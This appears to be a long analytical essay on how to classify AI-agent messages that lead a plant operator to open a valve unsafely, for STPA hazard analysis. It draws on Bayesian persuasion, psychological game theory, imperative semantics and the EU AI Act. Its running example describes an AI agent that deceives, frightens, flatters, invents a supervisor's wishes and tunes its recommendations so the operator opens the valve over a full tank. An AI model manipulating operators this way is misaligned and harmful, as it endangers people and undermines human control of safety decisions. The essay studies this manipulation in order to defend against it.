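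An analyst who asks only about beliefs concerning the process doesn't need to decide whether "Output matters more than safety tonight" expresses a belief or a desire. The scheme's subjects are the state of the process, its behaviour, its surroundings and other controllers. The message is about none of these, so the scheme doesn't cover it in either case. The operator knows that tank B is full, and a second gauge won't change their priorities.

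The exception is a value claim that rests on a factual one. An operator may take "Output comes first tonight" to mean that management has changed the priorities. If it hasn't, the operator has a false belief about management, which is another controller, and a phone call would correct it. If management has put output first, the call will only confirm the operator's belief. The plant then needs a limit that nobody on shift can trade against output, such as an interlock on valve 3.

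## Can every such effect be redescribed as a mistaken belief?

A defender of belief-based classification can suggest a belief to explain the effect of each of the seven valve messages. Together these suggestions amount to a reduction, the claim that messages affect what people do only by affecting what they believe.

The reduction is stronger than it looks, because two pieces of economic theory help an analyst find a belief behind almost any message. But many of these beliefs are true, and the scheme sorts messages by *mistaken* beliefs.

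### A longer list of subjects

One of the scheme's four subjects is other controllers, which already covers beliefs about the agent. If an analyst adds two more subjects, the operator and the operator's duties, every message has a class.

| Message | A belief that would explain the act | Is it mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| "Tank B is empty" | The tank has room | Yes |
| A true warning worded to frighten | Waiting is the greater danger | Yes, if the operator really thinks so |
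| A request from a friendly agent | I'd be letting a colleague down | Hard to say |
| A reminder of a promise | I owe it to the supervisor to finish tonight | Possibly not |
| "The valve opens in five minutes unless you stop it" | It will open without any help from me | No |
| "Open valve 3 now" | The agent expects me to open it | No |
| "Output comes first tonight, skip the second level check" | I should put output first tonight | Not if management has said so |

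The longer list is an improvement because it covers an agent that lies about what the supervisor wants, or that convinces operators they have a duty to keep it happy. The STPA handbook also offers some precedent for the list, in a footnote that treats even the tuning of a controller as a set of beliefs.

But only the false report is certain to produce a mistaken belief. An analyst can put a mistaken belief in every row only by using the catch-all belief that opening the valve was right, which doesn't help anyone choose a remedy.

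### Orders that inform

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves a result that seems to make it easy to explain an order's effect through beliefs, even though an order is neither true nor false. In the paper's model, a sender chooses in advance a rule for what to say in each situation. The receiver knows the rule, updates their beliefs correctly on hearing the message, and then does whatever seems best. Whatever messages the sender uses, the sender could do just as well by only recommending actions, and the receiver would always follow the recommendations.

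The proof merges reports that lead to the same act. Suppose two of the agent's reports lead the operator to open valve 3, one by making the operator 95% sure that this is safe and the other by making them 85% sure. If the agent replaces both reports with "Open valve 3", the operator can't tell which report it stands for, so they end up between 85% and 95% sure and still open the valve. Merging the reports for every act in this way leaves one recommendation for each act.

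Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can choose what to investigate but has to report the full result. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

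The same thing can happen with valve 3. Suppose opening it is safe with a probability of 0.7, and the operator opens it only when at least 80% sure. Without any message, the operator never opens it. The agent can read the level, the operator can't, and the agent wants the valve open as often as possible. It says "open" whenever this is safe and also on a fraction *q* of the unsafe occasions. An operator who hears "open" should then put the chance that it is safe at

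0.7/(0.7 + 0.3*q*)

This is at least 0.8 if *q* is at most 7/12. The table shows how often each case occurs when *q* = 7/12.

| | Agent says "open" | Agent says "wait" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening is safe | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| Opening is unsafe | 17.5% | 12.5% | 30% |
| Total | 87.5% | 12.5% | 100% |

When the operator hears "open", they correctly believe that the chance of safety is 80% (0.7/0.875), and they obey. Unsafe openings have risen from none to 17.5% of all occasions, even though the operator has not been wrong about anything.

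The operator has gained nothing either. Requiring 80% confidence before opening the valve means treating an unsafe opening as four times as bad as a safe one is good. If a safe opening is worth 1, the agent's recommendations are worth 0.7 − 4 × 0.175 = 0 on average, the same as never opening the valve. A plain report of the level would have been worth 0.7.

### Is it a flaw to be 80% sure?

This operator's process model is not obviously flawed. Leveson and Thomas call a process model flawed when it does not match reality, and on the unsafe occasions the operator is 80% sure that opening the valve is safe even though the tank is full. But a forecast of an 80% chance of sun isn't false just because it rains. Opening the valve is safe on 80 of every 100 occasions when the agent says "open", so the operator is not overconfident.

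The messages even make the operator's beliefs more accurate. A common way to score a probability is to square the gap between it and the truth, where the truth is 1 if opening is safe and 0 if it isn't. Without messages, the operator always puts the probability of safety at 0.7, and the average squared error is 0.21. With the agent's recommendations, the error falls to 0.14, although the operator opens the valve over a full tank more often.

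The best class for this case is a missing belief about the state of the process, since the operator doesn't know the level. That class leads to sensible remedies, such as a gauge the operator can read, or a rule that the agent report levels instead of recommending actions. But the operator lacked this belief before the agent sent its message, so the message did not cause the flaw.

The fault also lies more in the rule that generates the messages than in any single message. "Open" is an unsafe control action when the tank is full, but the operator obeys it because four out of five such recommendations are right. An analyst who examines messages one at a time will identify the bad one without seeing why it works. Publishing the agent's accuracy won't help, because this operator already knows it. Raising the operator's standard would help, because if the operator insisted on being 95% sure,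 the agent could cause unsafe openings on at most 3.7% of occasions.

The theorem gives the reduction only limited support, because its model leaves out every way a message can work other than by informing people. Kamenica and Gentzkow do not let the sender affect the receiver's payoffs in any way. Kamenica (2019) describes behaviour as the product of preferences, technology and information, and defines persuasion as influence through information alone. The theorem therefore shows that recommendations can achieve whatever any other informative message can, but not that a frightening warning or a promise works by informing people.

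The operator must also know the agent's rule, and in a real plant they probably would not. An operator who thinks the agent says "open" only when it is safe has an ordinary false belief about another controller, and will be certain that opening is safe rather than 80% sure.

An obedient operator, for whom an order replaces all other reasons, would behave exactly like the rational one until the agent's rule changed. If the agent began saying "open" on every occasion, the word would carry no information, and a rational operator who knew about the change would go back to being 70% sure it was safe and leave the valve shut. The obedient operator would still open it every time, which would be unsafe on 30% of occasions.

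### Beliefs inside the payoffs

Fear and guilt seem to change how good or bad an outcome is for someone, and in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model a message cannot do that. A defender of the reduction to beliefs can turn to psychological game theory, in which the value of an outcome depends partly on what people believe. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) credits John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti with pioneering this approach in 1989, after they pointed out that traditional game theory was poorly equipped to deal with emotions and concern about other people's opinions.

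The guilt explanation of promises is one example, since it makes breaking a promise cost more when the other person expected more. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, survey many others, including anger, regret, disappointment and the wish to look honest. They also give a formula for anxiety, taken from Andrew Caplin and John Leahy, in which uncertainty about the future is itself unpleasant. In a simplified form,

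cost of an option = expected harm + *θ* × variance of the harm

where *θ* is the person's sensitivity to anxiety. The variance measures how widely the possible harms are spread. For a harm of size *h* with probability *p*, it is *p*(1 − *p*)*h*².

In the earlier case where tank B is only nearly full, waiting brings a 10% chance of a harm of 50, and opening valve 3 brings a 15% chance of a harm of 40. The variances of the harm are 225 and 204, respectively.

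| Sensitivity to anxiety | Cost of waiting | Cost of opening | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| *θ* = 0 | 5 | 6 | Waits |
| *θ* = 0.1 | 5 + 22.5 = 27.5 | 6 + 20.4 = 26.4 | Opens |

The anxiety in the second row depends on belief. If the operator learned that the upstream unit could not overheat, waiting would no longer cause any anxiety. But both operators hold the same correct beliefs, and they act differently because of *θ*, which is not a belief. A message that raised someone's *θ*, making them more sensitive to uncertainty, could change what they did. In psychological game theory, payoffs depend on beliefs but also on other factors, such as *θ*.

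Disappointment is a stranger case. Battigalli and Dufwenberg analyse a game in which a person can take a sure payment or make a bet with an even chance of winning 2 or nothing. Suppose the sure payment is 0.6, and the person loses 2 units of satisfaction for every unit the result falls below what they expected when they planned. Someone who planned to bet expected 1 on average, and someone who planned to take the sure payment expected 0.6.

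| The person's plan | Value of taking 0.6 | Value of betting | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure payment | 0.6 | 0.4 | Takes it |
| Bet | −0.2 | 0 | Bets |

Whichever plan this person makes, following it becomes the better choice. A message could therefore change what they do just by changing their plan, for instance if someone talks early in the evening as though the bet were settled. Battigalli and Dufwenberg treat a plan as a belief about one's own future behaviour, so this effect can also be described as a change in belief. But the belief comes true whichever plan the person makes, so an analyst has no mistake to correct.

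Battigalli and Dufwenberg accept that some motives don't depend on beliefs in this way. Ordinary game theory can represent altruism or a dislike of inequality, and they describe the wish to keep one's word for its own sake as independent of beliefs. They also acknowledge that anxiety and anger can make people think less clearly, and that their theory cannot yet model this. That is a serious gap for hazard analysis, because an operator too frightened to remember the tank is one of the main cases the reduction needs to explain.

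### Does an order state a fact?

Linguists have a similar dispute about the meaning of imperatives, the sentence form people use for orders (reviewed in Kaufmann 2019, *Imperatives*). The dispute starts from the observation that "That's not true" is a very odd reply to "Close the window!", which suggests that an imperative doesn't express anything that could be true or false.

David Lewis proposed in 1970 that "Open the door" means the same as "I order you to open the door", which is true whenever the speaker is giving that order. He treated statements differently, because otherwise "The earth is flat" would mean "I assert that the earth is flat", which is true when a flat-earther says it.

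On Kaufmann's own theory, an imperative contains a hidden word like "should", so "Open valve 3" expresses the proposition that the operator should open valve 3. The imperative is appropriate only if the speaker counts as knowing what the relevant rules or goals require and everyone involved is willing to act on them. These conditions prevent anyone from using the sentence as a mere description. Kaufmann thinks this is why "That's not true" sounds wrong as a reply to an imperative, and that the reply tests whether a sentence is an assertion, not whether it has content that could be true.

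Paul Portner's theory separates orders from beliefs. A statement adds to the common ground, the information that the people in a conversation share, while an imperative adds an action to the hearer's to-do list. *A preference semantics for imperatives* cites this as a leading example of a theory on which imperatives don't mainly serve to rule out ways the world could be. The to-do list resembles the shopper's list in Anscombe's example, because the hearer is supposed to make the world fit it.

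Several facts about language favour Kaufmann's side. "Take the A-train" is a good answer to "How do I get to Harlem?", and the person who gives it may not care whether anyone takes the train. Condoravdi and Lauer, in *Imperatives*, question the view that an imperative simply creates an obligation. In Slovenian, an imperative can appear inside a description. A speaker can point to a bottle and say, roughly, "This is the wine that drink!", meaning the wine you should drink. Theories that give imperatives a hidden "should" explain this easily.

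On the other side, Roberts (2018), in *Speech Acts in Discourse Context*, cites evidence that all known languages distinguish statements, questions and imperatives, which would be surprising if an order were just another statement. Nate Charlow objects to Kaufmann that people can't think of an order the way they think of a proposition. Kaufmann answers that Charlow assumes, without argument, that a sentence's role in thought matters most and that its main content determines that role. Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, combines elements of both approaches by giving imperatives conditions under which someone realises them, instead of conditions under which they are true.

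On Kaufmann's account, an operator who accepts "Open valve 3 now" when the tank is full may well acquire a false belief about what they should do, whereas on Portner's they acquire a new item on a to-do list. But these are accounts of what sentences mean, and an operator can understand an order perfectly without obeying it. So even if Kaufmann is right, it doesn't follow that operators who obey do so because of what they believe.

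An item stays on a to-do list until somebody crosses it off, even if the reason for it no longer applies. An operator who learns at midnight that tank B is full may still have "open valve 3" on their list from ten o'clock. As a precaution, the plant could make every order to open a valve expire when the tank reaches a set level.

### A model is not a cause

The fact that an effect can be modelled as a belief doesn't show that a belief produced it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg make a similar point in defending psychological game theory. Some economists tell them the theory is unnecessary because some of its games can be rewritten as ordinary ones. The rewriting pretends that a passive observer, whose opinion a player cares about, reports that opinion and is rewarded for accuracy. The rewritten game gives the same predictions, but Battigalli and Dufwenberg reply that such rewriting confuses "formalism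 with reality", since the observer doesn't really do anything.

The same reply applies to someone who redescribes every motive as a belief. Giving too much weight to the burns ward led to the same choice as overestimating the chance of overheating, but stating the true odds would correct only the overestimate.

A belief can also result from the decision it is supposed to explain, which was a problem for some of the promise experiments. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues avoided this by asking recipients what they expected and telling deciders the answers before they chose, so that the deciders' beliefs came from the experimenters and not from their own intentions. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out the drawback that deciders also learned that the recipients had not known anyone would pass on their answers, and might have wondered what else the experimenters were hiding.

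A defender of the reduction can fairly say that interviews and questionnaires miss many of the beliefs that guide people, since an operator can rely on an assumption they have never put into words. But the analyst still shouldn't assume that the belief is there, and should look for other signs of it, such as whether the operator is surprised when the tank overflows.

Another possible defence is that a belief is only a convenient summary of someone's choices. Battigalli and Dufwenberg have met economists who think this, and reject the view because it conflicts with introspection and with how people use language. The view would also make the reduction useless here. If "the operator believed it was safe" just means that the operator opened the valve, it can't help predict whether a gauge would have stopped them.

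### A scheme that fits every case

Suppose the operator hears the agent's order and opens the valve. A defender of the reduction can say that the operator believed they should obey. If the operator refuses, the defender can say that they believed they shouldn't. Because the explanation fits both outcomes, it gives the analyst no reason to expect one rather than the other.

Critics similarly accuse psychological game theory of making almost everything possible. Battigalli and Dufwenberg answer that it is a language for building models, and that a particular model's predictions can still be wrong. They illustrate this with an experiment by Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi. People rolled a die where nobody else could see it, reported the number, and received money in proportion to it, except that a six paid nothing. If everyone had been honest, about 17% would have reported a five.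 If everyone had cared only about the money, all of them would have. In fact, 35% reported a five and 25% reported a four.

One explanation is that people dislike being thought to have cheated, and a four looks less suspicious than a five. If so, when an observer can see both the roll and the report, people should either tell the truth or lie as profitably as possible, because a small lie no longer hides anything. When Uri Gneezy and colleagues let an observer see both, behaviour moved in that direction.

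This is a good example of a belief-based explanation that could have failed. It is also relevant to messages, because an agent could truthfully remind the operator that the day shift will see who left the transfer unfinished. The reminder would work through a true belief about what other people will think.

Bayesian persuasion also makes predictions that could prove false. With the earlier figures, at least four in five openings must be safe if the operator is rational and understands the agent's rule. Since opening is safe on only 70% of occasions, unsafe openings can occur on at most 17.5% of occasions. If they occurred on 25%, either the operator would be mistaken about something or the agent's messages would be doing more than informing the operator. Asking the operator how often the agent is right would help to distinguish these explanations.

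A defender of the general reduction takes no such risk, because they can add whatever belief a case requires. The general theory of psychological games has a related weakness. According to *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games*, it is so abstract that it gives little guidance on how to model any particular motive. The remedy in both cases is to be specific. An analyst who thinks a promise works through a belief should say, before looking at what the operator did, which belief it is and how the operator would act without it.

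### Correcting the right belief

Suppose an operator knows that tank B is full but opens valve 3 to keep a promise. Telling them the level again will not stop them. The obvious reply is that the analyst has corrected the wrong belief, and should instead correct the operator's belief that they owe it to the supervisor to finish tonight. If the supervisor then phones and says, "Leave it until morning," the operator leaves the valve shut, and redescribing the effect as a mistaken belief seems to have passed the test.

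Whether the call corrected a mistake depends on what the supervisor wanted beforehand. If the supervisor had never cared when the transfer finished, the operator was mistaken and the call corrected that. If the supervisor did care but has now given way, the operator's belief was true until the call, which changed the operator's duty and therefore the belief. The correction test does not allow this second kind of change, because the analyst may only tell the recipient what is already true.

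The two calls may use the same words, but if the call corrected a mistake, the plant needs an agent that doesn't exaggerate, and if the supervisor gave in, the plant needs a supervisor who is awake and willing to release people from their promises.

A defender can also say that the operator heard the correction without accepting it. People do discount what they are told, as the operator who was attached to the agent discounted the gauge. But if the only evidence that the operator did not accept the correction is that they opened the valve, no experiment could count against the reduction. The analyst should therefore decide beforehand what would count as acceptance, such as giving a realistic estimate of the chance of an overflow. If the operator gives one and then opens the valve, the belief has been corrected and something else led them to act.

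### Counting one effect twice

Conversely, an analyst who gives fear, trust and promises their own categories may count some effects twice, because some of them do work through mistaken beliefs. Suppose a plant records 60 unsafe openings, of which 50 involved a false belief, 40 involved fear and 30 involved both. Adding the two categories gives 90 rather than 60. If fear worked in those 30 cases only by distorting the operator's estimate of the danger, remedies aimed at beliefs could prevent 50 of the openings, and only the other 10 would need remedies aimed at fear alone.

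Experiments can check for this by trying two remedies separately and together. One is to state the true odds of overheating, and the other is a delay that gives the operator time to calm down. The table gives invented figures for the share of frightened operators who open the valve.

| Remedy | Fear works only by distorting the estimate | Fear also works in another way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
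| True odds | 10% | 25% |
| Delay | 10% | 25% |
| Both | 10% | 10% |

In the middle column, either remedy alone restores a sensible estimate, so the second adds nothing. In the right-hand column, each remedy addresses something the other doesn't. A plant whose results matched the middle column could save the cost of one remedy.

It might still be wise to keep the delay, because an operator who remains frightened may form another false belief, which the plant may not have a gauge for.

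## Which categories would serve a safety analyst best?

An analyst sorts messages in order to decide what to change at the plant, so the best categories are the ones that lead to good changes. There are three main candidates:

- Widened belief classes keep the four flaws (false, missing, outdated and overconfident) and add the operator and the operator's duties to the four subjects, which makes 4 × 6 = 24 classes.
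- STPA's existing causes put each message under controller failure, control algorithm, control input or process model.
- A dedicated list has seven classes: belief, emotion, trust, commitment, default, instruction, and goals and procedures.

A good scheme has a class for every harmful message and little overlap between classes. Two analysts using it should usually assign a message to the same class, and that class should suggest a fix.

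### Seven messages in three schemes

| Message | Widened belief classes | STPA's causes | Dedicated list | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tank B is empty" | False, state of the process | Process model | Belief | The agent must not report tank B as empty while it is full |
| A true warning worded to frighten | False, behaviour of the process, if the operator overestimates the danger | Control algorithm | Emotion | After such a warning, a colleague who has not read it must decide about valve 3 |
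| A request from a friendly agent | Overconfident, other controllers, if the operator overrates the agent | Control input or process model | Trust | An agent that offers companionship must not make requests about valves |
| A reminder of a promise | False, duties, if the supervisor would be happy to wait | Control algorithm | Commitment | The agent must not ask operators for promises about production |
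| "The valve opens in five minutes unless you stop it" | Missing, behaviour of the process, if the operator has not read the notice | Control algorithm or process model | Default | Valve 3 must stay shut unless someone opens it |
| "Open valve 3 now" | Missing, state of the process, if the operator has not read the gauge | Control input | Instruction | The operator must refuse orders to open valve 3 when tank B reads above 90% |
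| "Output comes first tonight, skip the second level check" | False, duties, if management has not changed its priorities | Control algorithm, altered by a control input | Goals and procedures | The agent must not set priorities or suspend checks |

Six of the seven belief classes apply only if a condition holds. When the condition fails, the operator has no mistaken belief and the message fits no class. The classes also overlap, since an outdated belief is usually false too.

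STPA's causes cover all seven messages, but four of the messages can fall under the control algorithm, and each of those four needs a different constraint. An analyst who knows only that a message affects the control algorithm still has to do most of the work of finding the right constraint.

The dedicated list gives each message a class of its own, as expected, because the list was drawn up from these same messages. Other messages fit it less well. If the agent puts an "open valve 3" button under an ordinary status report, the button makes opening the valve easier but belongs to none of the seven classes. If the agent sends 200 routine notices during an alarm, the operator may miss the one that matters. STPA handles the notices better, because it treats a busy controller's failure to take in correct feedback as a problem with the process model.

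An interlock that keeps valve 3 shut while tank B is full would stop all seven messages from causing an overflow. An analyst who can have one fitted should do so before sorting the messages. Categories are more useful for decisions no device can make, such as whether it is safe to send a repair crew below the tank. They also matter if operators can override the interlock in an emergency, because any of the seven messages could then be about the override.

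### When a belief label leads to the wrong fix

Suppose the operator opens valve 3 on the agent's order without looking at the gauge. The widened belief scheme classifies this as a missing belief about the state of the process, and the obvious fix is a more accurate level reading.

Making the gauge more accurate would achieve little if the operator rarely looks at it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operator looks at the gauge after 10% of orders, the gauge is right 95% of the time, and the operator always refuses if it reads full. The operator then catches 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% of bad orders. A gauge that is right 99% of the time raises this to 9.9%. If the operator instead looks at the old gauge after 60% of orders, the operator catches 57%.

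A defender of the scheme could instead classify the message by the operator's false belief that they had no duty to check. That would lead to training, a more sensible fix. But the scheme gives the analyst no reason to prefer this class, and some operators who know they should check will still obey. The label "instruction" leads more directly to the useful questions of whether the operator could have noticed the problem and would have felt able to refuse.

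### When a separate category adds nothing

The dedicated list can also mislead by making one problem look like two. If an operator follows the agent only because they overestimate its accuracy, "trust" and "overconfident belief about another controller" describe the same problem, and an analyst would use the same fix for either, which is to publish the agent's accuracy.

A separate category may even lead an analyst to miss a lie. Suppose the agent says that the supervisor is counting on the transfer, but the supervisor has never mentioned it. An analyst who labels this "commitment" may ban requests for promises, which leaves the agent free to invent the supervisor's wishes in other ways. It would be better to forbid the agent from reporting instructions or expectations that nobody has expressed.

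Two categories are worth separating only if some messages in one need a different constraint from those in the other. Emotion and belief are worth separating because stating the true odds corrects a mistaken estimate but not fear. Fear and dread can probably share a category, since the same constraints would work for both.

### Sorting by what the speaker does

In the 1970s the philosopher John Searle divided speech acts into five kinds. Assertives are claims about how things are, and directives are attempts to get the hearer to do something. Commissives, such as promises and offers, commit the speaker to a future action. Expressives convey a feeling, as thanks and apologies do. Declarations, such as an employer's "You're fired," change a situation just by being said, provided the speaker has the right standing.

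This classification covers what a speaker does in saying something, not the effect on the hearer. J. L. Austin, whose work Searle developed, distinguished the two. For example, warning someone is an act the speaker performs, and frightening them is an effect the warning may have.

Searle's scheme is a poor guide to fixes for the valve messages. The false report, the true warning and the reminder are all assertives, although they need different constraints. The friendly request and the order are both directives. "Output comes first tonight" might be a declaration, but only if the agent has the authority to set priorities.

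The operator made the promise, which is a commissive. The agent's own messages were a directive at the start of the shift, when it asked for the promise, and an assertive at midnight, when it mentioned the promise. Analysts need to read the whole exchange, because if they classify only the midnight message, they will miss the request that made that message effective.

One practical advantage of Searle's scheme is that people can usually apply it without knowing what the reader thinks or feels. A plant could check a transcript against the rule "The agent may report levels but must not issue directives about valves." The check would not be fully reliable, because a sentence like "The day shift would have had valve 3 open by now" is an assertive in form, but most operators would recognise it as a request.

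### Sorting by how a message persuades

The published work most similar to the dedicated list is *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024). They reviewed research in several fields and held workshops with academics, then grouped features of AI systems under six mechanisms of persuasion. They also ranked the mechanisms by how likely each is to harm people's ability to decide for themselves. The right-hand column of the table is an interpretation.

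| Mechanism | Some of its features | Risk of harm | Nearest valve message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | False authority, misrepresented identity | Higher | "Tank B is empty", if the agent is deceiving the operator |
| Manipulative strategies | Guilt, fear, threats, pressure to conform | Higher | The frightening warning |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring, claims of a relationship | Intermediate | The friendly request |
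| Anthropomorphism | Saying "I", a human name, simulated feelings | Intermediate | The friendly request |
| Alteration of choice environment | Defaults, anchoring, framing | Intermediate | The five-minute notice |
| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to their views | Lower | The friendly request, if it mentions the daughter's exams |

El-Sayed and colleagues define persuasion to include changes in behaviour and preferences as well as beliefs, whereas an earlier definition they cite describes AI persuasion as a process that alters users' beliefs. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and point out that exploiting someone's emotions doesn't necessarily give them a false belief.

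The six mechanisms have gaps as categories for hazard analysis. Neither "Open valve 3 now" nor an instruction to skip a check has an obvious place unless the agent claims an authority it lacks. A reminder of a promise fits only if it counts as an appeal to guilt. El-Sayed and colleagues consider an exhaustive list infeasible, and they acknowledge that features may overlap and that one feature may contribute to several mechanisms.

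They do include threats and promises of reward, which the dedicated list lacks and which can work through entirely true beliefs. El-Sayed and colleagues note that a promised reward deceives nobody if it is paid. For example, an agent might tell an operator, "You'll get a £50 bonus if the transfer finishes tonight." If the plant pays the bonus, the message is true, but it still changes what opening the valve is worth to the operator. An analyst could put the offer under goals and procedures, and would need to add a constraint, for example that the agent must not offer rewards or threaten penalties.

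The ranking is less useful to a safety analyst because it concerns harm to a person's autonomy. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who hears good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal and cannot know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. They class this as rational persuasion, a harmless process even though the outcome may be terrible. Hazard analysis is concerned with the outcome, so a polite, well-argued case for opening valve 3 would need as much attention as a manipulative one.

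The fixes El-Sayed and colleagues propose for these mechanisms are mainly ones AI developers can make, such as instructing a model not to manipulate, training classifiers to detect manipulation, and having testers try to provoke it. A plant that buys its agent from a supplier can ask for these fixes, but it has more direct control over its own gauges, staffing and rules.

### Sorting by what the law forbids

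The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation by AI without requiring that they produce a false belief. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The techniques must also lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

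The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a practice is banned only if it meets all of these conditions. A true warning could in principle meet them all, if the agent used it to frighten an operator out of thinking clearly and someone was badly hurt. An honest but mistaken "Open valve 3 now" probably could not, even though the overflow would be just as dangerous, because a plain order is not a manipulative technique.

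A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. According to the European Commission's *Recital 29*, these vulnerabilities can arise from age, disability, or a social or economic situation such as extreme poverty. The examples don't include tiredness at the end of a night shift, which a safety analyst would also want to consider.

The European Union amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left the bans on manipulation and exploitation unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, and the earlier ones have applied since 2 February 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines do not cover the new bans.

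*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* gives the example of a general-purpose chatbot that may manipulate and deceive people. Under the guidelines, the provider should take proportionate measures before putting the chatbot on the market, such as safe design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use, and user control. The list is sensible, but it doesn't match measures to kinds of message. A plant can use Article 5 to identify an illegal agent, but it needs other categories to make a legal agent safe.

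### Would two analysts agree?

No published test appears to compare how consistently analysts apply the three schemes. The nearest evidence comes from Google DeepMind's manipulation study, in which Akbulut and colleagues tested how well a language model could recognise eight manipulative cues drawn from El-Sayed and colleagues' work.

The model was right on 94.8% of clear examples that two to five professors had labelled. The researchers then made a harder set by collecting up to 100 replies for each cue that an earlier version of the model had flagged. The updated model's accuracy on this set was only 57.3%, measured against two people's judgements.

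They also asked experts to label a small number of the hard replies, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for luck:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters each find a cue in half of the replies. They would disagree on about 50% of replies by chance, so if they disagree on about 43%, alpha is 1 − 0.43/0.50 = 0.14. Their 57% agreement is only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

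Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the model, and −0.046 between the experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign that the model had learned a more stable, if conservative, idea of the cues. That may be so, but 0.15 is still far below the figure of about 0.8 that researchers commonly look for.

These figures probably overstate the problem for everyday use, because the hard set contained no obvious negatives and the experts labelled few replies. But they may also understate it, because a rater can find a guilt appeal in the text, whereas an analyst who assigns a message to "trust" or "missing belief" has to judge its effect on the reader. Sharma and colleagues' ratings of conversations with Claude were usually within one level of a human's, but agreeing within one level is easier than choosing the same class.

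Researchers could compare the schemes fairly by giving analysts the same incidents, including what the operator knew at the time, and assigning each analyst one scheme at random. They would then compare the safety constraints the analysts wrote and check in a simulator whether those constraints prevented the act. Simply counting matching labels would favor vague schemes, since two analysts would always agree if the only class was "the message caused the act".

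### Several labels for one message

Many messages work in more than one way. One example is "You promised Sam you'd finish tonight, and Sam will be in real trouble if you don't. Open valve 3 now." The message draws on a commitment, arouses guilt and gives an order. If Sam will not be in trouble, it also creates a false belief.

An analyst who must choose one label will lose at least two of the likely constraints. Akbulut and colleagues avoided this by allowing several cue labels per reply. They reported the share of replies with any cue separately from the share with each cue, so a reply with three cues did not count as three manipulative replies. An analyst can label and count incidents the same way.

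Using several labels makes full agreement harder. If two analysts agree on each label 90% of the time, independently of the others, they will agree on all the labels in 66% of cases with four classes (0.9⁴), 48% with seven (0.9⁷) and 8% with 24 (0.9²⁴). These figures are too low, because analysts won't disagree about classes that plainly don't apply, but the problem still counts against the widened belief scheme.

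A longer list also takes more time. For ten unsafe acts by the operator, asking how a message in each class could cause each act takes 40 questions with STPA's causes, 70 with the dedicated list and 240 with the widened belief classes. These totals don't grow with the number of possible messages, but seven labels can combine in 127 ways. Instead of working through the combinations in advance, it is more practical to consider each class separately, write a sample message or two for it, and then add any other labels that would change the constraint.

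### Prompts under STPA's headings

A safety analyst would probably do best to keep STPA's headings and use the dedicated list as prompts beneath them. Barrett and colleagues did something similar for loss of control. They put AI-related prompts under the parts of the control loop to help people responsible for a system find causes they might overlook. Their prompts are for a simple control system, so a plant with several agents would need more of them.

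For messages, the prompts might look like this:

| Heading | Category | Question for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Process model | Belief | What would the reader believe, or fail to learn, and is the belief accurate? |
| How the process model forms | Trust | What later evidence would the reader discount or stop looking for? |
| Control algorithm | Emotion | Which danger would the reader picture, and which would they forget? |
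| Control algorithm | Commitment | What has the reader promised, and who can release them? |
| Control algorithm | Goals and procedures | What would the reader now want, and which checks would they skip? |
| Control input | Instruction | Could the reader notice a bad order and refuse it? |
| The agent's own control actions | Default | What happens if the reader does nothing? |

Trust has its own heading, taken from the extensions of STPA for human controllers, because it can change how people treat evidence that the message didn't mention. The default belongs with the agent's own control actions because the danger comes from the timer, regardless of the notice's content. Rewards and threats can go under goals.

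It makes sense to start with belief, because an analyst can check a claim about a tank against a gauge but has no such check for a feeling. If knowing the true facts would not have stopped the act, the analyst moves on to the other questions. The analyst can add a question when an incident calls for a constraint that none of the existing questions would have suggested, but does not need to add one just because somebody has thought of a new message.
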